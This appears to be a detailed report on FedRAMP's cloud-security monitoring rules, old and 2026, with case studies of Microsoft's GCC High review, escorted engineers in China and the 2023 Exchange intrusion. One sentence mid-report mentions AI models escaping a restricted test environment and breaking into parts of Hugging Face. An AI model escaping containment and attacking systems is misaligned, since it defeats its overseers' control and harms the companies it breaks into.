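When a provider falls short under the older procedure, the playbook recommends that agencies choose from four steps of increasing severity:

1. In a detailed finding review, the official asks the provider to explain the cause of a problem and how it will fix it.
2. A corrective action plan requires the provider to investigate the root cause and commit to dates for each part of the repair. The provider's system owner, a more senior person than its usual security contact, must sign the plan.
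3. Under a suspension, the agency temporarily withdraws its authorization and may stop using the service.
4. With revocation, the agency ends its authorization and moves its data to another service.

The official first compares the problem with the provider's past performance and may decide only to watch the provider more closely. Otherwise the official warns the provider, considers its reply and announces a decision, including what the provider must do to return to good standing. In a severe case, the official can act without a warning. The agency must tell FedRAMP about any suspension or revocation.

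FedRAMP also suggests triggers for the first two steps, from which agencies can pick. The main ones are below.

| What happens | Minimum step |
|---|---|
| Five high-severity entries are more than 30 days old, or ten moderate ones more than 90 days old | Finding review |
| Five high-severity entries are more than 60 days old, or ten moderate ones more than 120 days old | Corrective action plan |
| At least 10 percent of the submitted scans lack a login | Finding review, or a corrective action plan if it happens again within six months |
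| The number of unique weaknesses rises by 20 percent or by ten, whichever is greater, since authorization | Finding review |
| The monthly files are late or inaccurate | Finding review |
| The provider has four security incidents within six months | Finding review |
| The provider reports an incident late (the playbook allows one hour) | Corrective action plan |
| The provider makes a significant change without telling the agency | Corrective action plan |
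| The yearly assessment package is late | Corrective action plan |
| The provider hides known problems or deliberately manipulates its scans | Corrective action plan |

Our company would face a finding review for its failed logins even if the official approved its deviation request.

Fixed triggers help because a provider knows in advance what will happen, and an agency doesn't have to argue about every missed deadline. But some are badly designed. A provider that deliberately manipulates its scans faces the same minimum step as one that delivers its yearly assessment package a day late. The agency can respond more harshly, but suspension would be a more sensible minimum for falsifying evidence, because the whole arrangement depends on that evidence.

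The thresholds for overdue repairs are also generous. An intruder may need only one high-severity weakness, but a provider could leave four open for a year without reaching the threshold of five.

Triggering a review when the number of weaknesses rises can discourage providers from looking for them. Suppose our company had 55 unique weaknesses when its first agency authorized it, and 62 in October. A 20 percent increase triggers a finding review, so its threshold is 66. If the company bought a better scanner that found four more old flaws, it would face a review even though those flaws were already there. It can ask the agency to reset the starting figure, but it might find it easier to keep the old scanner.

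Suspension and revocation are hard to use because they also hurt the agencies that use the service. An agency that runs its payroll on a service cannot switch it off without a replacement, and moving the data may take months. Providers know this, so the threat is probably weakest for the services agencies depend on most.

### How much the package proves

From a series of monthly packages, an agency can see how fast the provider repairs serious flaws, whether the same flaw keeps coming back, and whether the inventory changes when the provider says nothing has changed. A yearly assessment is likely to miss these things. A provider can tidy up its service for one visit a year more easily than it can keep twelve monthly packages consistent with one another.

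Monthly scanning can leave a flaw open for a long time, though. Suppose a researcher publishes a high-severity flaw the day after our company's scan. The company may not detect it until the next scan about 30 days later, and then has another 30 days to repair it. An attacker could therefore have about 60 days to use the flaw without the company missing a deadline, unless the flaw enters CISA's catalog and gets a shorter one. A moderate flaw could stay open for about 120 days.

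Scanners also find only the kinds of problems they are programmed to recognize. They do not detect an intruder who logs in with a stolen password, an administrator who copies files he has no reason to read, or a missing visitor log at a data center.

The package is also weaker evidence than an outsider's scan because the provider controls nearly everything about it. Its staff choose which machines to scan and when, create the accounts that the scanner uses, and upload the results. The engineers who run the scan may also have to repair what it finds. They could make the results look better without lying by putting off fixing a broken scanner login, since a scanner that can't log in to a machine finds fewer of its weaknesses.

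If the provider runs the scans during an assessment, FedRAMP's playbook requires the assessor to watch or otherwise check the results. It does not require anyone to watch the ordinary monthly scans. The playbook also lists deliberate manipulation among the triggers, so FedRAMP evidently considered it possible. Evidence that the scanner's settings have not changed is a useful safeguard, but the provider supplies that evidence too.

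An outside assessor's scan also has limits, because the assessor needs login accounts from the provider, might scan only once a year, and knows the system less well than the people who run it. The best use of the two scans would be to compare them, which an agency could do with little effort if it receives both sets of scan files. If the assessor scans in October and finds 90 unique weaknesses where the provider's October scan found 62, the agency has reason to doubt the other eleven monthly packages as well.

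In *What's Changing in 2026*, FedRAMP complains that for most people involved, "continuous monitoring" had come to mean vulnerability scans. On paper, the older procedure also covered changes to the service and security incidents. Scans probably took over because they produce numbers that an agency can compare every month, while nothing in the ordinary package measures whether the provider's staff would notice an intruder.

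FedRAMP also says that providers mostly used plans of action to accept weaknesses for long periods. The 2026 rules therefore replace the plan with a list of "Accepted Weaknesses". FedRAMP gives no figures for how many entries stayed open or for how long, so outsiders cannot check the claim. It is believable because operational requirements and waits for suppliers let a provider keep a weakness for years without breaking a rule. The new name describes this practice more accurately, but the old plan's fixed detection dates were useful because they showed how long a supposedly temporary weakness had existed.

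The more urgent criticism is that the monthly routine prioritizes the wrong weaknesses. On 10 June 2026, CISA ordered agencies to rank repairs by whether outsiders can reach the flaw, whether attackers already use it, whether they can automate the attack, and how much damage it could do. Six days later, FedRAMP called the monthly scanning process "insufficient" to meet that order. Under the older procedure, a provider has 30 days to repair a flaw with a high base score, whether it is on a public login page or an isolated test server. The provider can request more time for the test server, but the older deadlines require it to repair the login page sooner only if the flaw is in CISA's catalog.

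## Continuous detection and quarterly reports under the 2026 rules

Under the 2026 rules, a provider rates each weakness by the harm it could do to agencies and reports on all of them every month. Every three months it also sends agencies a broader summary of the service's security. FedRAMP is introducing these duties in stages. An existing Rev5 service has these dates:

| Duty | Mandatory from | Grace period ends |
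|---|---|---|
| Detecting, rating and reporting vulnerabilities | 7 December 2026 | 7 March 2027 |
| Reporting incidents by the new deadlines | 1 January 2027 | 1 June 2027 |
| Quarterly reports and review meetings | 2 April 2027 | 1 October 2027 |

The vulnerability dates are the same for 20x. The other two duties have applied to new 20x certifications since 4 July 2026. They will apply to existing 20x services from 1 January 2027, with a grace period until the first independent assessment that starts after that date. A Rev5 provider may send the new vulnerability reports over the winter while still holding the older monthly meetings.

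### Why the vulnerability rules came first

FedRAMP had planned to make the vulnerability rules mandatory on 1 June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. It moved the date up because of Binding Operational Directive 26-04, CISA's June order to rank repairs by risk. Under the directive, agencies repair high-risk vulnerabilities quickly and defer action on lower-risk ones (CISA, 2026). The directive binds civilian agencies but not their contractors, according to a law firm's alert, *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), although CISA told agencies to review their contracts.

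FedRAMP turned the directive into requirements for providers. Agencies must start following the directive's repair times on 7 December 2026, and FedRAMP chose the same start date for its own rules. In notice NTC-0014, FedRAMP said CISA had confirmed that a provider following these rules will meet or exceed the directive's expectations.

The notice gave Rev5 providers less than six months, although some had already tried the rules in an open trial from February to May. In July, FedRAMP's *Emergency Test* (2026) required every provider to confirm that it would adopt them by the deadline, and 99 percent of services responded. But in mid-November providers were still "scrambling" to comply, according to Doubleday's *FedRAMP pushes new cyber vulnerability rules to keep pace with AI*. On 10 November FedRAMP announced that it would ask providers about their progress in its next test message.

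Some companies objected that they lacked the resources to deal with exploitable weaknesses within days. Pete Waterman, FedRAMP's director, answered that such companies should not be allowed to sell to agencies, according to SC Media's *FedRAMP director warns tech companies against selling to federal agencies* (2026). He spoke shortly after AI models had escaped a restricted test environment and used previously unknown flaws to break into parts of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

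### What counts as a vulnerability

The older routine mostly tracked known flaws in software. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Detection and Response* (2026) covers any weakness, whether the provider learns of it from a scan, a penetration test, an outside researcher or an incident.

It also covers failures of the detection process. In the October example, our case-management company would have to rate, fix and report its 24 failed scanner logins as a vulnerability. Failed logins, which used to make the company's results look better, now add an entry to the report. But the company still has to notice the failure, and it chooses the rating.

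An outdated statement in the Security Decision Record counts too. For example, the company might replace its login system in March but still have the old one in the record in April. Agencies rely on the record when they decide which risks to accept, so an error in it can mislead them as badly as an unreported flaw, even though an intruder can't use the error to break in.

### How often the provider checks

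FedRAMP's rules use "must" for binding requirements and "should" for recommendations that a provider can depart from. Most of the new checking intervals are recommendations.

| What the provider checks | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sample of similar machines, for vulnerabilities | Should: every 7 days | Should: every 3 days | Should: every day |
| Everything likely to drift from its intended settings | Should: every month | Should: every 14 days | Should: every 7 days |
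| Everything else | Should: every 6 months | Should: every month | Should: every month |
| Whether machines are set up and working as documented (20x) | Must: every 7 days | Must: every 3 days | No interval yet |
| The same (Rev5) | Should: every month | Must: every month | Must: every month |

At Classes B through D, the provider must also check things that are not machines, such as written procedures, at least every three months.

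A 30-person company with a 20x Class C certification must therefore confirm the state of its machines ten times as often as a large provider with a Rev5 Class D certification, which covers more sensitive data. FedRAMP probably wanted to spare older systems that lack the automation for frequent checks. But the rules don't require offerings certified at High, including AWS GovCloud and Azure, to be checked more often than under the old monthly scans. Their providers will probably follow the recommendations to check more often, given their size and skill.

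The new rules are also looser on sampling, as they no longer require random selection or an official's approval. A provider may sample effectively identical machines unless this makes detection less effective, and the provider decides whether it does.

### Rating a weakness

The provider must make three judgments about each weakness it finds. FedRAMP's *Vulnerability Evaluation and Reporting* (2026) recommends making them within seven days of detection for Class B, five for Class C and two for Class D.

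The provider first decides whether an attacker could likely exploit the weakness in this particular service. FedRAMP believes that most flaws that scanners find are not likely to be exploitable, because an attack would need circumstances that do not occur in normal operation. FedRAMP lists factors to consider, such as how much access an attacker would gain, but declines to recommend a method. The provider must assume that attackers can automate an attack unless it has evidence that they cannot.

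The provider then decides whether the weakness is reachable from the internet. Even a machine without a public address can have a reachable weakness. Suppose the case database accepts connections only from the company's own application servers, but the application passes it text that anyone can type into a public search box. A stranger could use the search box to send the database a malicious command, so the weakness is internet-reachable. It no longer counts as reachable if the company installs a filter that removes such commands before they get to the database.

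The third judgment is the likely harm to agencies. It was originally rated from 1 to 5, and FedRAMP added a rating of 0 on 5 October 2026.

| Rating | Likely effect if someone exploits the weakness |
|---|---|
| N0 | Almost certainly none |
| N1 | Minimal, for one or more agencies |
| N2 | Narrow, for one or more agencies |
| N3 | Disruptive for one agency |
| N4 | Debilitating for one agency, or disruptive for several |
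| N5 | Debilitating for several agencies |

Since N5 requires harm to several agencies, a weakness in a service with only one agency customer cannot rate above N4, even if it could stop all of that agency's work. This makes sense for a program that protects the whole government, but it gives less protection to an agency that relies on a product no other agency uses.

### One weakness through the repair table

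The three judgments together determine how quickly the provider should act. These are the times for Class D, counted from the end of the evaluation:

| Rating | Exploitable and internet-reachable | Exploitable but not reachable | Not likely exploitable |
|---|---|---|---|
| N5 | 12 hours | 1 day | 8 days |
| N4 | 2 days | 8 days | 32 days |
| N3 | 8 days | 16 days | 64 days |
| N2 | 24 days | 96 days | 192 days |

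The times are mostly longer for the lower Classes. For example, a provider has four days for an exploitable, reachable N4 weakness at Class C and eight at Class B. The table has no row for N1, so the provider handles N1 weaknesses during routine work as it thinks necessary.

Suppose a provider runs a Class D evidence archive for several federal investigative agencies and finds a flaw in the program that converts one agency's uploaded documents. An attacker could use the flaw to destroy that agency's files and halt its investigations, so the provider rates the flaw N4.

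The provider should act within two days if anyone can send a document to the program through a public web page, and within eight days if only staff on an internal network can. If the attack works only when a certain feature is on, and the provider switched that feature off years ago, the flaw is not likely exploitable and the provider has 32 days.

Under the older procedure, the provider would have 30 days from detection in all three cases if the base score were high. Under the new rules, it has four, ten and 34 days, including two days for the evaluation. The new table is therefore much stricter about the public web page and slightly more lenient about the disabled feature. Class C allows 64 days for an N4 weakness that is not likely exploitable, more than double the old limit for a high score.

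The provider can meet the deadline by eliminating the flaw or by lowering its rating. For example, it might restrict the program to the current day's uploads, so that an attack would disrupt the agency's work without stopping it. The flaw would then be N3, with eight days in the first column. The rule is unclear about whether the count starts again after each reduction. If it does, a provider could take several small steps and keep a flaw open well past the first deadline.

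All the time limits in the table are recommendations, worded with "should". Providers must track, evaluate and respond to all vulnerabilities "promptly", but the rules set no binding number of days. A provider that takes five days to deal with the public web page has missed a recommendation and must explain the delay in its monthly report, but the delay alone does not break a rule. FedRAMP also uses "should" for flaws listed in CISA's catalog of known attacks, although NTC-0014 describes those repairs as required unless there are valid technical reasons against them. The notice also calls all the time limits maximums, which is stronger than the wording of the rules.

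### The monthly vulnerability report

The provider must still report on vulnerabilities every month, in a form that people can read. For each weakness, the report gives:

- the provider's tracking number, when and how it found the weakness, and when it finished the evaluation
- whether the weakness is exploitable and internet-reachable
- its past and current ratings, with the date of each reduction
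- the target and expected date of the next reduction
- whether it is overdue or likely to become so, and why
- anything else that would help agencies judge or reduce the risk, and how the provider finally dealt with it

FedRAMP recommends that providers also publish this history as data that an agency's software can collect, updated every 14 days for Class C and every seven days for Class D.

If a provider has not fully mitigated or removed a weakness within 192 days of evaluation, or does not intend to, it must label the weakness an accepted vulnerability and explain why. The report still shows when the provider detected the weakness, so an agency can see how old it is, as it could in the old plan of action. But the provider applies the label itself, whereas an operational requirement needed the official's approval.

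FedRAMP advises agencies to read only the overdue and accepted entries rated above N2, unless the provider recommends action or the agency's own system is especially sensitive. This is realistic for an agency that uses dozens of cloud services. But if a provider rates a weakness N2 when it deserves N3, probably no agency will read about it.

### The quarterly report and review

The Ongoing Certification Report covers the service more broadly. Under FedRAMP's *Collaborative Continuous Monitoring* (2026), the provider must summarize at least the following every three months:

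- changes to its certification documents, and those it plans for the next three months or more
- accepted vulnerabilities
- "transformative" changes to the service
- new advice on how to configure and use the service safely
- all agencies that use the product directly
- reportable incidents, or a statement that there were none
- what it learned from any incidents and what it is changing as a result

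The list of agencies is a useful addition because an agency with doubts about a service can find others to consult. The provider must also take questions about each report and share a summary of the questions and answers without naming who asked.

Agencies must review every report to see whether the changes in it affect the risk they accepted. FedRAMP derives this duty from existing law and policy, but the monitoring rules set no penalty for an agency that ignores it. FedRAMP asks providers to avoid sending reports at the beginning, middle and end of each quarter so that hundreds don't arrive in the same week.

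Class C and D providers must also hold a review meeting every three months. Class B providers should hold one, and Class A providers may. The meeting should take place between three and ten business days after the report, so that agencies have time to read it. The provider covers the parts of the report it considers most relevant to agencies. It should record the meeting and exclude third parties that have no specific reason to attend, because agencies speak less freely in front of them. FedRAMP treats the assessor as relevant to the meeting by default. This is a small improvement on the older meetings, which assessors usually attended only to present results.

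Unlike the older joint review, the meeting does not decide on deviation requests. In the October example, the case-management company would itself lower the rating of its overdue flaw and show the change in its next monthly report. The agencies could object, but the new deadline would apply in the meantime.

### Change notices

Under the older procedure, a provider asked for approval before making a significant change to its service. According to FedRAMP's summary of the 2026 rules, providers now send notices instead, following requirements that depend on the category of change.

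A provider with 40 agency customers gains a lot from this, since one slow official can no longer hold up a security improvement for the other 39. But the agencies lose the chance to stop a bad change before it happens. If our case-management company moves its files to a new database that an agency distrusts, the agency can complain, restrict what it stores there or leave the service. Leaving is expensive, so the notice is most useful if it arrives while the company can still change its plans.

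### Incident reports

FedRAMP's *Incident Communications Procedures* (2025) required providers to report an incident within one hour of identifying it, regardless of severity. FedRAMP's *Incident Evaluation and Communication* (2026) sets deadlines that depend on the Class and the same N-ratings.

| Report | Class B | Class C | Class D |
|---|---|---|---|
| First report, N3 to N5 | 6 hours | 1 hour | 15 minutes |
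| First report, N2 | 1 business day | 24 hours | 1 hour |
| First report, N1 | 1 business day | 1 business day | 1 hour |
| Updates, N3 to N5 | 1 business day | 6 hours | 3 hours |
| Final report after recovery, N3 to N5 | 3 business days | 6 hours | 3 hours |

Rating an incident is optional, but an unrated incident counts as N5. Since N3, N4 and N5 have the same deadlines, a provider gains time only by rating an incident N1 or N2.

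The 15-minute deadline is less demanding than it appears, because it starts only after the provider has decided that the incident is reportable and has rated it or accepted the default. The provider must make that decision "promptly", but there is no fixed limit. A provider that spends six hours deciding and then reports in ten minutes has met the deadline, although an agency might reasonably dispute whether six hours was prompt.

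FedRAMP has also narrowed what providers must report. An incident is reportable only if it affects, or is likely to affect, the confidentiality or integrity of federal customer data. Mondaq's *FedRAMP Solicits Public Comment On Overhaul To Incident Communications Procedures* (2026) called this trigger "significantly narrower" when FedRAMP proposed it in April. Providers instead use public status pages or similar channels to disclose incidents that only make a service unavailable, and must show at least 30 days of past availability there, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026). Agencies will therefore receive fewer alerts about brief outages, although a day without its system may do an emergency service more damage than a leaked file.

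At Classes C and D, a provider should treat an exploitable, internet-reachable weakness rated N4 or N5 as a reportable incident, even before anyone has attacked, until it has lowered the rating to N3. In the evidence archive, the provider would tell agencies about the flaw behind its public web page within 15 minutes of identifying it as reportable, and then work on it for up to two days. Under the older routine, an agency might first have seen the flaw in the next monthly package.

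### What happens to a provider that fails

FedRAMP proposed a detailed set of penalties in FedRAMP's *RFC-0026 Clarifying CA-7 Continuous Monitoring Expectations for Rev5 Providers*. It was aimed at providers that kept the older monthly meetings. Such a provider would have failed by missing a meeting or by not sharing the required vulnerability information in any month. Each failure would have restarted a 12-month count:

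1. After the first failure, FedRAMP would tell all agencies and request a corrective action plan, with a month of grace.
2. After the second, it would tell agencies again and request an updated plan.
3. After the third, it would mark the service as in remediation on the Marketplace and publish a summary of the failures.
4. After the fourth, it would warn agencies that revocation was pending.
5. After the fifth, it would revoke the certification and remove the service from the Marketplace for at least six months. The provider would then need a full new assessment to return.

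This five-step sequence seems to have been dropped. In its June outcome notice, FedRAMP removed nearly all the extra guidance it had attached to controls, where the sequence would have gone. Neither the notice nor the final monitoring rules mention it. The proposal would have let Rev5 providers choose between the new vulnerability rules and monthly scans, but FedRAMP has since made the new rules mandatory for all of them.

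The remaining penalties vary by rule. FedRAMP says it will revoke the certification of any service that still does not follow the vulnerability rules when their grace period ends. If a provider's incident procedures are faulty, FedRAMP requests a plan and allows three months before it may revoke certification. It also warns that recklessly or deliberately misrating vulnerabilities will count against a provider's certification. The monitoring rules set no specific penalty for a late quarterly report or a missed meeting.

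The threat of revocation is credible, at least for small services. In July, FedRAMP (2026) publicly started the revocation process against the ten services that had ignored its test message, including products from Accenture and CGI. It is not yet known whether FedRAMP would revoke a service as widely used as Azure over late vulnerability reports.

### Better priorities, less raw data

FedRAMP's main argument for the new rules is that they direct effort to the weaknesses that matter. Jay Gazlay, who works on vulnerability management at CISA, supports this view in MeriTalk's *CISA Official*. He says that most vulnerabilities "can be safely ignored" and that teams should concentrate on internet-facing systems and on flaws that attackers are known to use. If he is right, much of the effort spent on the old routine was wasted.

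The main objection is that the provider now makes nearly all the judgments. In the Class D example, deciding that a reachable flaw is not likely exploitable extends the time from two days to 32, a factor of 16, and no official has to agree. Under the older procedure, lowering a flaw from high to moderate required approval and tripled the time. A vendor's commentary in Federal News Network, *What software vendors need to know about the new FedRAMP rules* (2026), says that providers with the best evidence will do better than those with the shortest list of findings, because "Evidence buys time." This is good advice for honest providers, but a dishonest one would also try to produce such evidence.

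Agencies also receive less material for checking these judgments. The new monthly report doesn't have to include the inventory or the scan files, which exposed the unscanned and unlisted servers in the October package. A reviewer would learn of such problems only if the company detected them and reported them as vulnerabilities. FedRAMP can demand more detail once a suspected problem has led to an investigation or a corrective action plan.

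How much agencies lose depends on how many of them read the old files, and FedRAMP gives no figures on this. An agency that never opened them loses nothing it was using and gains a shorter report that it might read. But the old files also let an agency with suspicions after a breach check earlier months, even if nobody had read the files at the time.

Coalfire's *FedRAMP NTC-0014 New Rules New Expectations for Cloud Service Providers* reports a different worry among critics, that providers will race to meet the automation and reporting requirements without becoming more secure. Coalfire is paid to assess providers and has an interest in how demanding the rules look, but the worry is reasonable, because a provider can report data on time every week about the wrong set of machines. Gazlay himself stresses that ranking depends on a complete inventory, which the ranking rules cannot supply.

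FedRAMP's answer to careless rating is that providers who do it are more likely to suffer a damaging attack. That is probably true, but agencies would bear much of the damage. An honest rating can also become wrong later. Gazlay described how his team used an advanced AI model to turn a relatively minor flaw, which could only interrupt a service, into a way to run an attacker's own code. A provider that had correctly rated such a flaw N2 and not likely exploitable would have 192 days to deal with it, and might not look at it again before somebody did the same.

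The new rules seem better than the old ones for competent, honest providers, which will repair their most dangerous weaknesses sooner, but they are a weaker check on providers that are neither. FedRAMP could close much of this gap by having assessors draw a random sample of the weaknesses that a provider marked as not likely exploitable and rate them again from the original scan files. Assessors must already check each year that the provider follows the rating rules, so the main new requirements would be to choose the sample themselves and publish how often they disagreed with the provider's ratings.

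## What the record of Azure, AWS and Google Cloud shows

FedRAMP spent nearly five years reviewing Microsoft's Government Community Cloud High (GCC High) and then certified it without resolving its main questions. GCC High is a version of Office 365 for sensitive government data that includes email and the meeting software Teams. ProPublica reconstructed the review in March 2026 from internal memos, emails and meeting minutes, and from interviews with seven current and former government employees and contractors. The case helps in judging whether FedRAMP can refuse a product the government already depends on.

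### The review of GCC High

GCC High took the older agency route. Microsoft hired Coalfire to assess it and later replaced Coalfire with Kratos. The Department of Justice did its own evaluation, and in early 2020 its deputy chief information officer, Melinda Rogers, authorized the product for use across the department. GCC High went to FedRAMP for final review that April.

FedRAMP's reviewers asked for data flow diagrams, which trace data from server to server and show where it is encrypted. If an email passes through five servers and one link between them is unencrypted, an intruder on that link can read the email. A general statement that the service encrypts data in transit would not reveal this gap.

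Microsoft objected that drawing such diagrams for every service in GCC High was too difficult, so the reviewers agreed to start with Exchange Online, the email service. Months later, according to a former reviewer, Microsoft sent a paper on its encryption strategy that left out where encryption began and ended. FedRAMP supplied a template, but the diagrams Microsoft returned still lacked the detail FedRAMP wanted, and the reviewers never moved on to other services.

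John Bergin, Microsoft's main contact for the review, blamed FedRAMP for having no standard for diagrams, though he accepted that something was always missing from Microsoft's. Microsoft says it supplied "comprehensive documentation" and found other ways to share the information. Bergin's complaint is partly fair, but the template should have removed much of the doubt.

People familiar with Microsoft's technology gave ProPublica another explanation, that the company had built its cloud services on decades-old code and its own engineers had struggled to map them. That would be worse than reluctance, because a company can't confirm that it encrypts data along an entire route if it can't trace the route. Microsoft says that its platform is unusually broad and that its cloud products meet federal requirements.

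A former reviewer told ProPublica that both assessors, Coalfire and Kratos, admitted to FedRAMP in 2020 that it was "difficult to impossible" to get enough information from Microsoft for a proper assessment. Yet Kratos officially recommended GCC High. Kratos stands by its recommendation and denies that it would ever approve a product it could not fully vet. It says that Microsoft supplied all the required diagrams and that its talks with FedRAMP were ordinary collaboration. Coalfire asked for written questions and then declined to answer them. Microsoft said it knew of no private warnings.

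Cloud providers pay their own assessors, so FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to tell it in confidence about problems they would not put in an official report. GSA now says assessors should instead record such problems as formal findings, so that the provider can fix them. GSA is right, because although a private warning may help FedRAMP's reviewers, an agency that reads only the official package sees the assessor's recommendation without the doubts.

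FedRAMP came to believe that Kratos should push Microsoft harder, and put the firm on a corrective action plan. Kratos disagreed but gave some of its assessors more training. This is a rare public example of FedRAMP disciplining an assessment firm.

In October 2023, FedRAMP's interim director, Brian Conrad, ended the review by email. He wrote that his staff had spent 480 hours on it and held 18 technical sessions with Microsoft, but still lacked the diagrams. If Microsoft wanted a certification, it would have to start again. For one person, 480 hours is 12 weeks of work, which is not much for a product of this size, and it was spread over three years. FedRAMP probably spent far more of that time waiting for Microsoft's answers than reading them.

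Microsoft and the Justice Department resisted. At a meeting that December, Bergin argued that FedRAMP should essentially accept the findings of Justice and the assessor. Rogers, by then the department's chief information officer, sided with him. Bergin later told ProPublica that if FedRAMP distrusted an assessor it had approved, it should take that up with the assessor. He has a point, but FedRAMP's review would serve little purpose if it had to accept a report its staff believed was incomplete.

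Pete Waterman became director in the summer of 2024 and restarted the review with a new team. The team set aside the diagrams and tried to examine Microsoft's evidence. It got through only two services, Exchange Online and Teams, and found fundamental problems, including with vulnerability scanning and timely repair. In an internal summary, the team reported a "lack of confidence in assessing the system's overall security posture".

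FedRAMP certified GCC High anyway on 26 December 2024, with conditions for continued oversight. In an attached cover report, it described the deficiencies, noted unknown risks, and urged agencies to read the package carefully and take their questions to Microsoft. Microsoft says it has met the conditions and never received the team's critical findings. Bergin called the findings "pretty damning" when ProPublica read them to him.

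GSA did not answer questions about GCC High, but said that FedRAMP's role in general is to give agencies enough information to make their own decisions, not to decide whether a service is secure enough. The certification is hard to defend even by that standard, because the team had concluded that the missing documentation impaired agencies' ability to make informed decisions about risk. The cover report did tell agencies that information was missing, but few could expect to get it from Microsoft when FedRAMP had failed to do so in almost five years.

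### Documents and recollections

ProPublica's central claims come from documents, while some of the most damaging details come from people's memories.

| Claim | Basis | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| FedRAMP ended the review in 2023 because it lacked visibility into Microsoft's encryption | Conrad's email | Microsoft says it provided comprehensive documentation |
| Reviewers found a problem each time they managed to look inside part of the system | Minutes of a meeting with Justice officials | Microsoft says its products meet federal requirements |
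| The 2024 team lacked confidence in the product's security | Internal summary of its findings | Microsoft says it never received this feedback |
| Coalfire and Kratos privately said they could not get enough information | One former reviewer | Kratos denies it, and Coalfire declined to answer |
| FedRAMP put Kratos on a corrective action plan | A former reviewer; Kratos acknowledges the action | Kratos disagreed with it |
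| Rogers criticized FedRAMP's work at the December 2023 meeting | Two people who attended | Microsoft says she considers FedRAMP's approach misguided |
| The cover report warned agencies of unknown risks | People familiar with the report | GSA did not answer questions about GCC High |

The documents come mostly from FedRAMP's side of the dispute. They are good evidence of what its reviewers thought and when, but weaker evidence that Microsoft's encryption had gaps, because the reviewers complained that they couldn't tell whether it did. ProPublica does not report that anyone broke into GCC High.

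Microsoft hired Rogers in 2025. The company says her hiring had "absolutely no connection" with the decisions on GCC High, and ProPublica presents no evidence of one.

### How existing use weakened the power to refuse

FedRAMP's rules let agencies use GCC High while the review continued. The Marketplace listed it as "in process", which gave Microsoft free publicity, and other agencies took Justice's decision as a sign that the product met federal standards. Defense contractors, which must use cloud products that meet FedRAMP's standards, also adopted GCC High. Microsoft told them that it met those standards, although FedRAMP had not certified it, and sold it to companies such as Boeing. When the review stalled, some contractors feared that they were breaking their contracts, and Pentagon officials called FedRAMP to ask about it.

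Refusing authorization became more disruptive as the product gained customers. In April 2020, a refusal would mainly have affected the Justice Department, but by late 2024 it would have affected many agencies and contractors. The team wrote in its summary that refusing would affect agencies already using the product, and that an authorization with conditions offered "better value".

This argument was reasonable given where FedRAMP stood by then, because agencies could not quickly replace their email and the conditions gave FedRAMP some influence over Microsoft. But under these rules a provider gains customers by answering slowly, whether or not it delays on purpose. The sponsoring agency also has a reason to take the provider's side. Justice could not easily give up GCC High, and Rogers would have faced much of the blame if intruders had broken into a product she had authorized and FedRAMP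 had rejected.

FedRAMP could have limited the damage by barring new agencies from adopting GCC High until it received the diagrams. Justice could have kept using the product, and refusing authorization would have been little harder than in 2020. The 20x route avoids part of the problem because no agency has to authorize a product first, but it does not help with products already in wide use and is not yet open at the level GCC High needs.

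### Engineers in China under US escorts

In July 2025, ProPublica revealed that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain the Defense Department's cloud systems. The department requires people who handle its sensitive data to be US citizens or permanent residents. Microsoft therefore used US personnel with security clearances, called "digital escorts", to supervise the foreign engineers' work.

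According to ProPublica, the escorts often lacked the expertise to supervise engineers with far more advanced skills. If an engineer runs a long program to repair a server, an escort who cannot read the code will not notice a line that copies data elsewhere. Microsoft says it trained escorts to protect sensitive data, monitored the sessions closely and used other safeguards.

Microsoft also says it disclosed the practice and the government approved it. ProPublica obtained the system security plan that Microsoft submitted to the department's IT agency in February 2025. About two-thirds of the way through the 125-page document, Microsoft explained that screened staff escort unscreened staff who need access to Azure Government. It did not mention that the unscreened staff included foreigners working abroad, or that some escorts worked for a staffing company. An official reading this could easily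 have assumed that the unscreened staff were Americans awaiting background checks.

It is unclear how much the assessor, Kratos, knew. Microsoft told ProPublica that it had demonstrated the escort process to Kratos but not directly to federal officials. Kratos did not answer when ProPublica asked whether its assessors knew that unscreened staff could be foreign. It said that its work determines whether a provider has documented its controls accurately, but did not say whether Microsoft had done so in this plan. A former Microsoft employee who had worked with Kratos described the assessment process as "leading the witness". Kratos "vehemently" rejected the suggestion that clients pay for the result they want, and pointed to its outside accreditation.

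The Defense Department applies the citizenship rule in addition to FedRAMP's requirements. An assessor could therefore confirm that every unscreened engineer had an escort without asking where the engineer was. John Sherman, a former chief information officer of the department, called it a case of "not asking the perfect question" and said that Microsoft should admit the practice was wrong. Microsoft knew both the rule and where its engineers worked, so it was in a much better position to raise the issue than an official who had to guess what to ask.

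GCC High used the same arrangement. The Justice Department bars foreigners from maintaining its systems without a waiver, but an employee there told ProPublica that department officials learned of the arrangement from the press. Microsoft acknowledges that its written plan for GCC High did not mention foreign engineers but says it told Justice officials about them before 2020.

After the first article, Microsoft stopped using engineers in China for Defense Department work, and later for government systems generally. In August 2025, the Defense Secretary's office said it had completed an investigation and identified possible actions, but would not describe them. The department left open the use of escorted engineers from other countries for infrastructure support, as long as they could view systems but not change them. ProPublica's articles do not report that any of the engineers stole data.

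### The 2023 intrusion into Exchange Online

In May and June 2023, intruders read email belonging to the US commerce secretary, the US ambassador to China and more than 500 other people. The fullest account is the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024). The Board, a panel of government officials and private experts that studied major incidents, linked the intruders to China.

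When a user logs in, Microsoft's identity system issues a token, a digital pass that the email service accepts in place of a password. The system signs each token with a secret key so that the email service can check that the token is genuine. The intruders had obtained one of these keys, so they could make their own tokens without knowing anyone's password.

Microsoft had created the key in 2016 for consumer accounts and had meant to retire it in March 2021. But after a large outage that year, the company stopped replacing keys by hand, and it had not finished an automatic system to do the job, so the old key still worked in 2023. Because of a separate flaw, the service for organizations also accepted tokens signed with the consumer key. Together, the two faults let the intruders open essentially any Exchange Online mailbox. They downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

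The State Department, not Microsoft, discovered the intrusion. The department's security staff had written their own alarm, which relied on a log of who had opened which emails. Microsoft supplied that log only to customers with a more expensive license. On 16 June 2023 the department contacted Microsoft, which took another ten days to work out that the intruders were forging tokens.

In September 2023, Microsoft published a likely explanation of how the intruders had obtained the key, but soon found it had no evidence for part of the explanation. Microsoft corrected it six months later, after repeated questions from the Board. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft still did not know how or when the intruders had obtained the key. The Board called the intrusion preventable and Microsoft's security culture inadequate.

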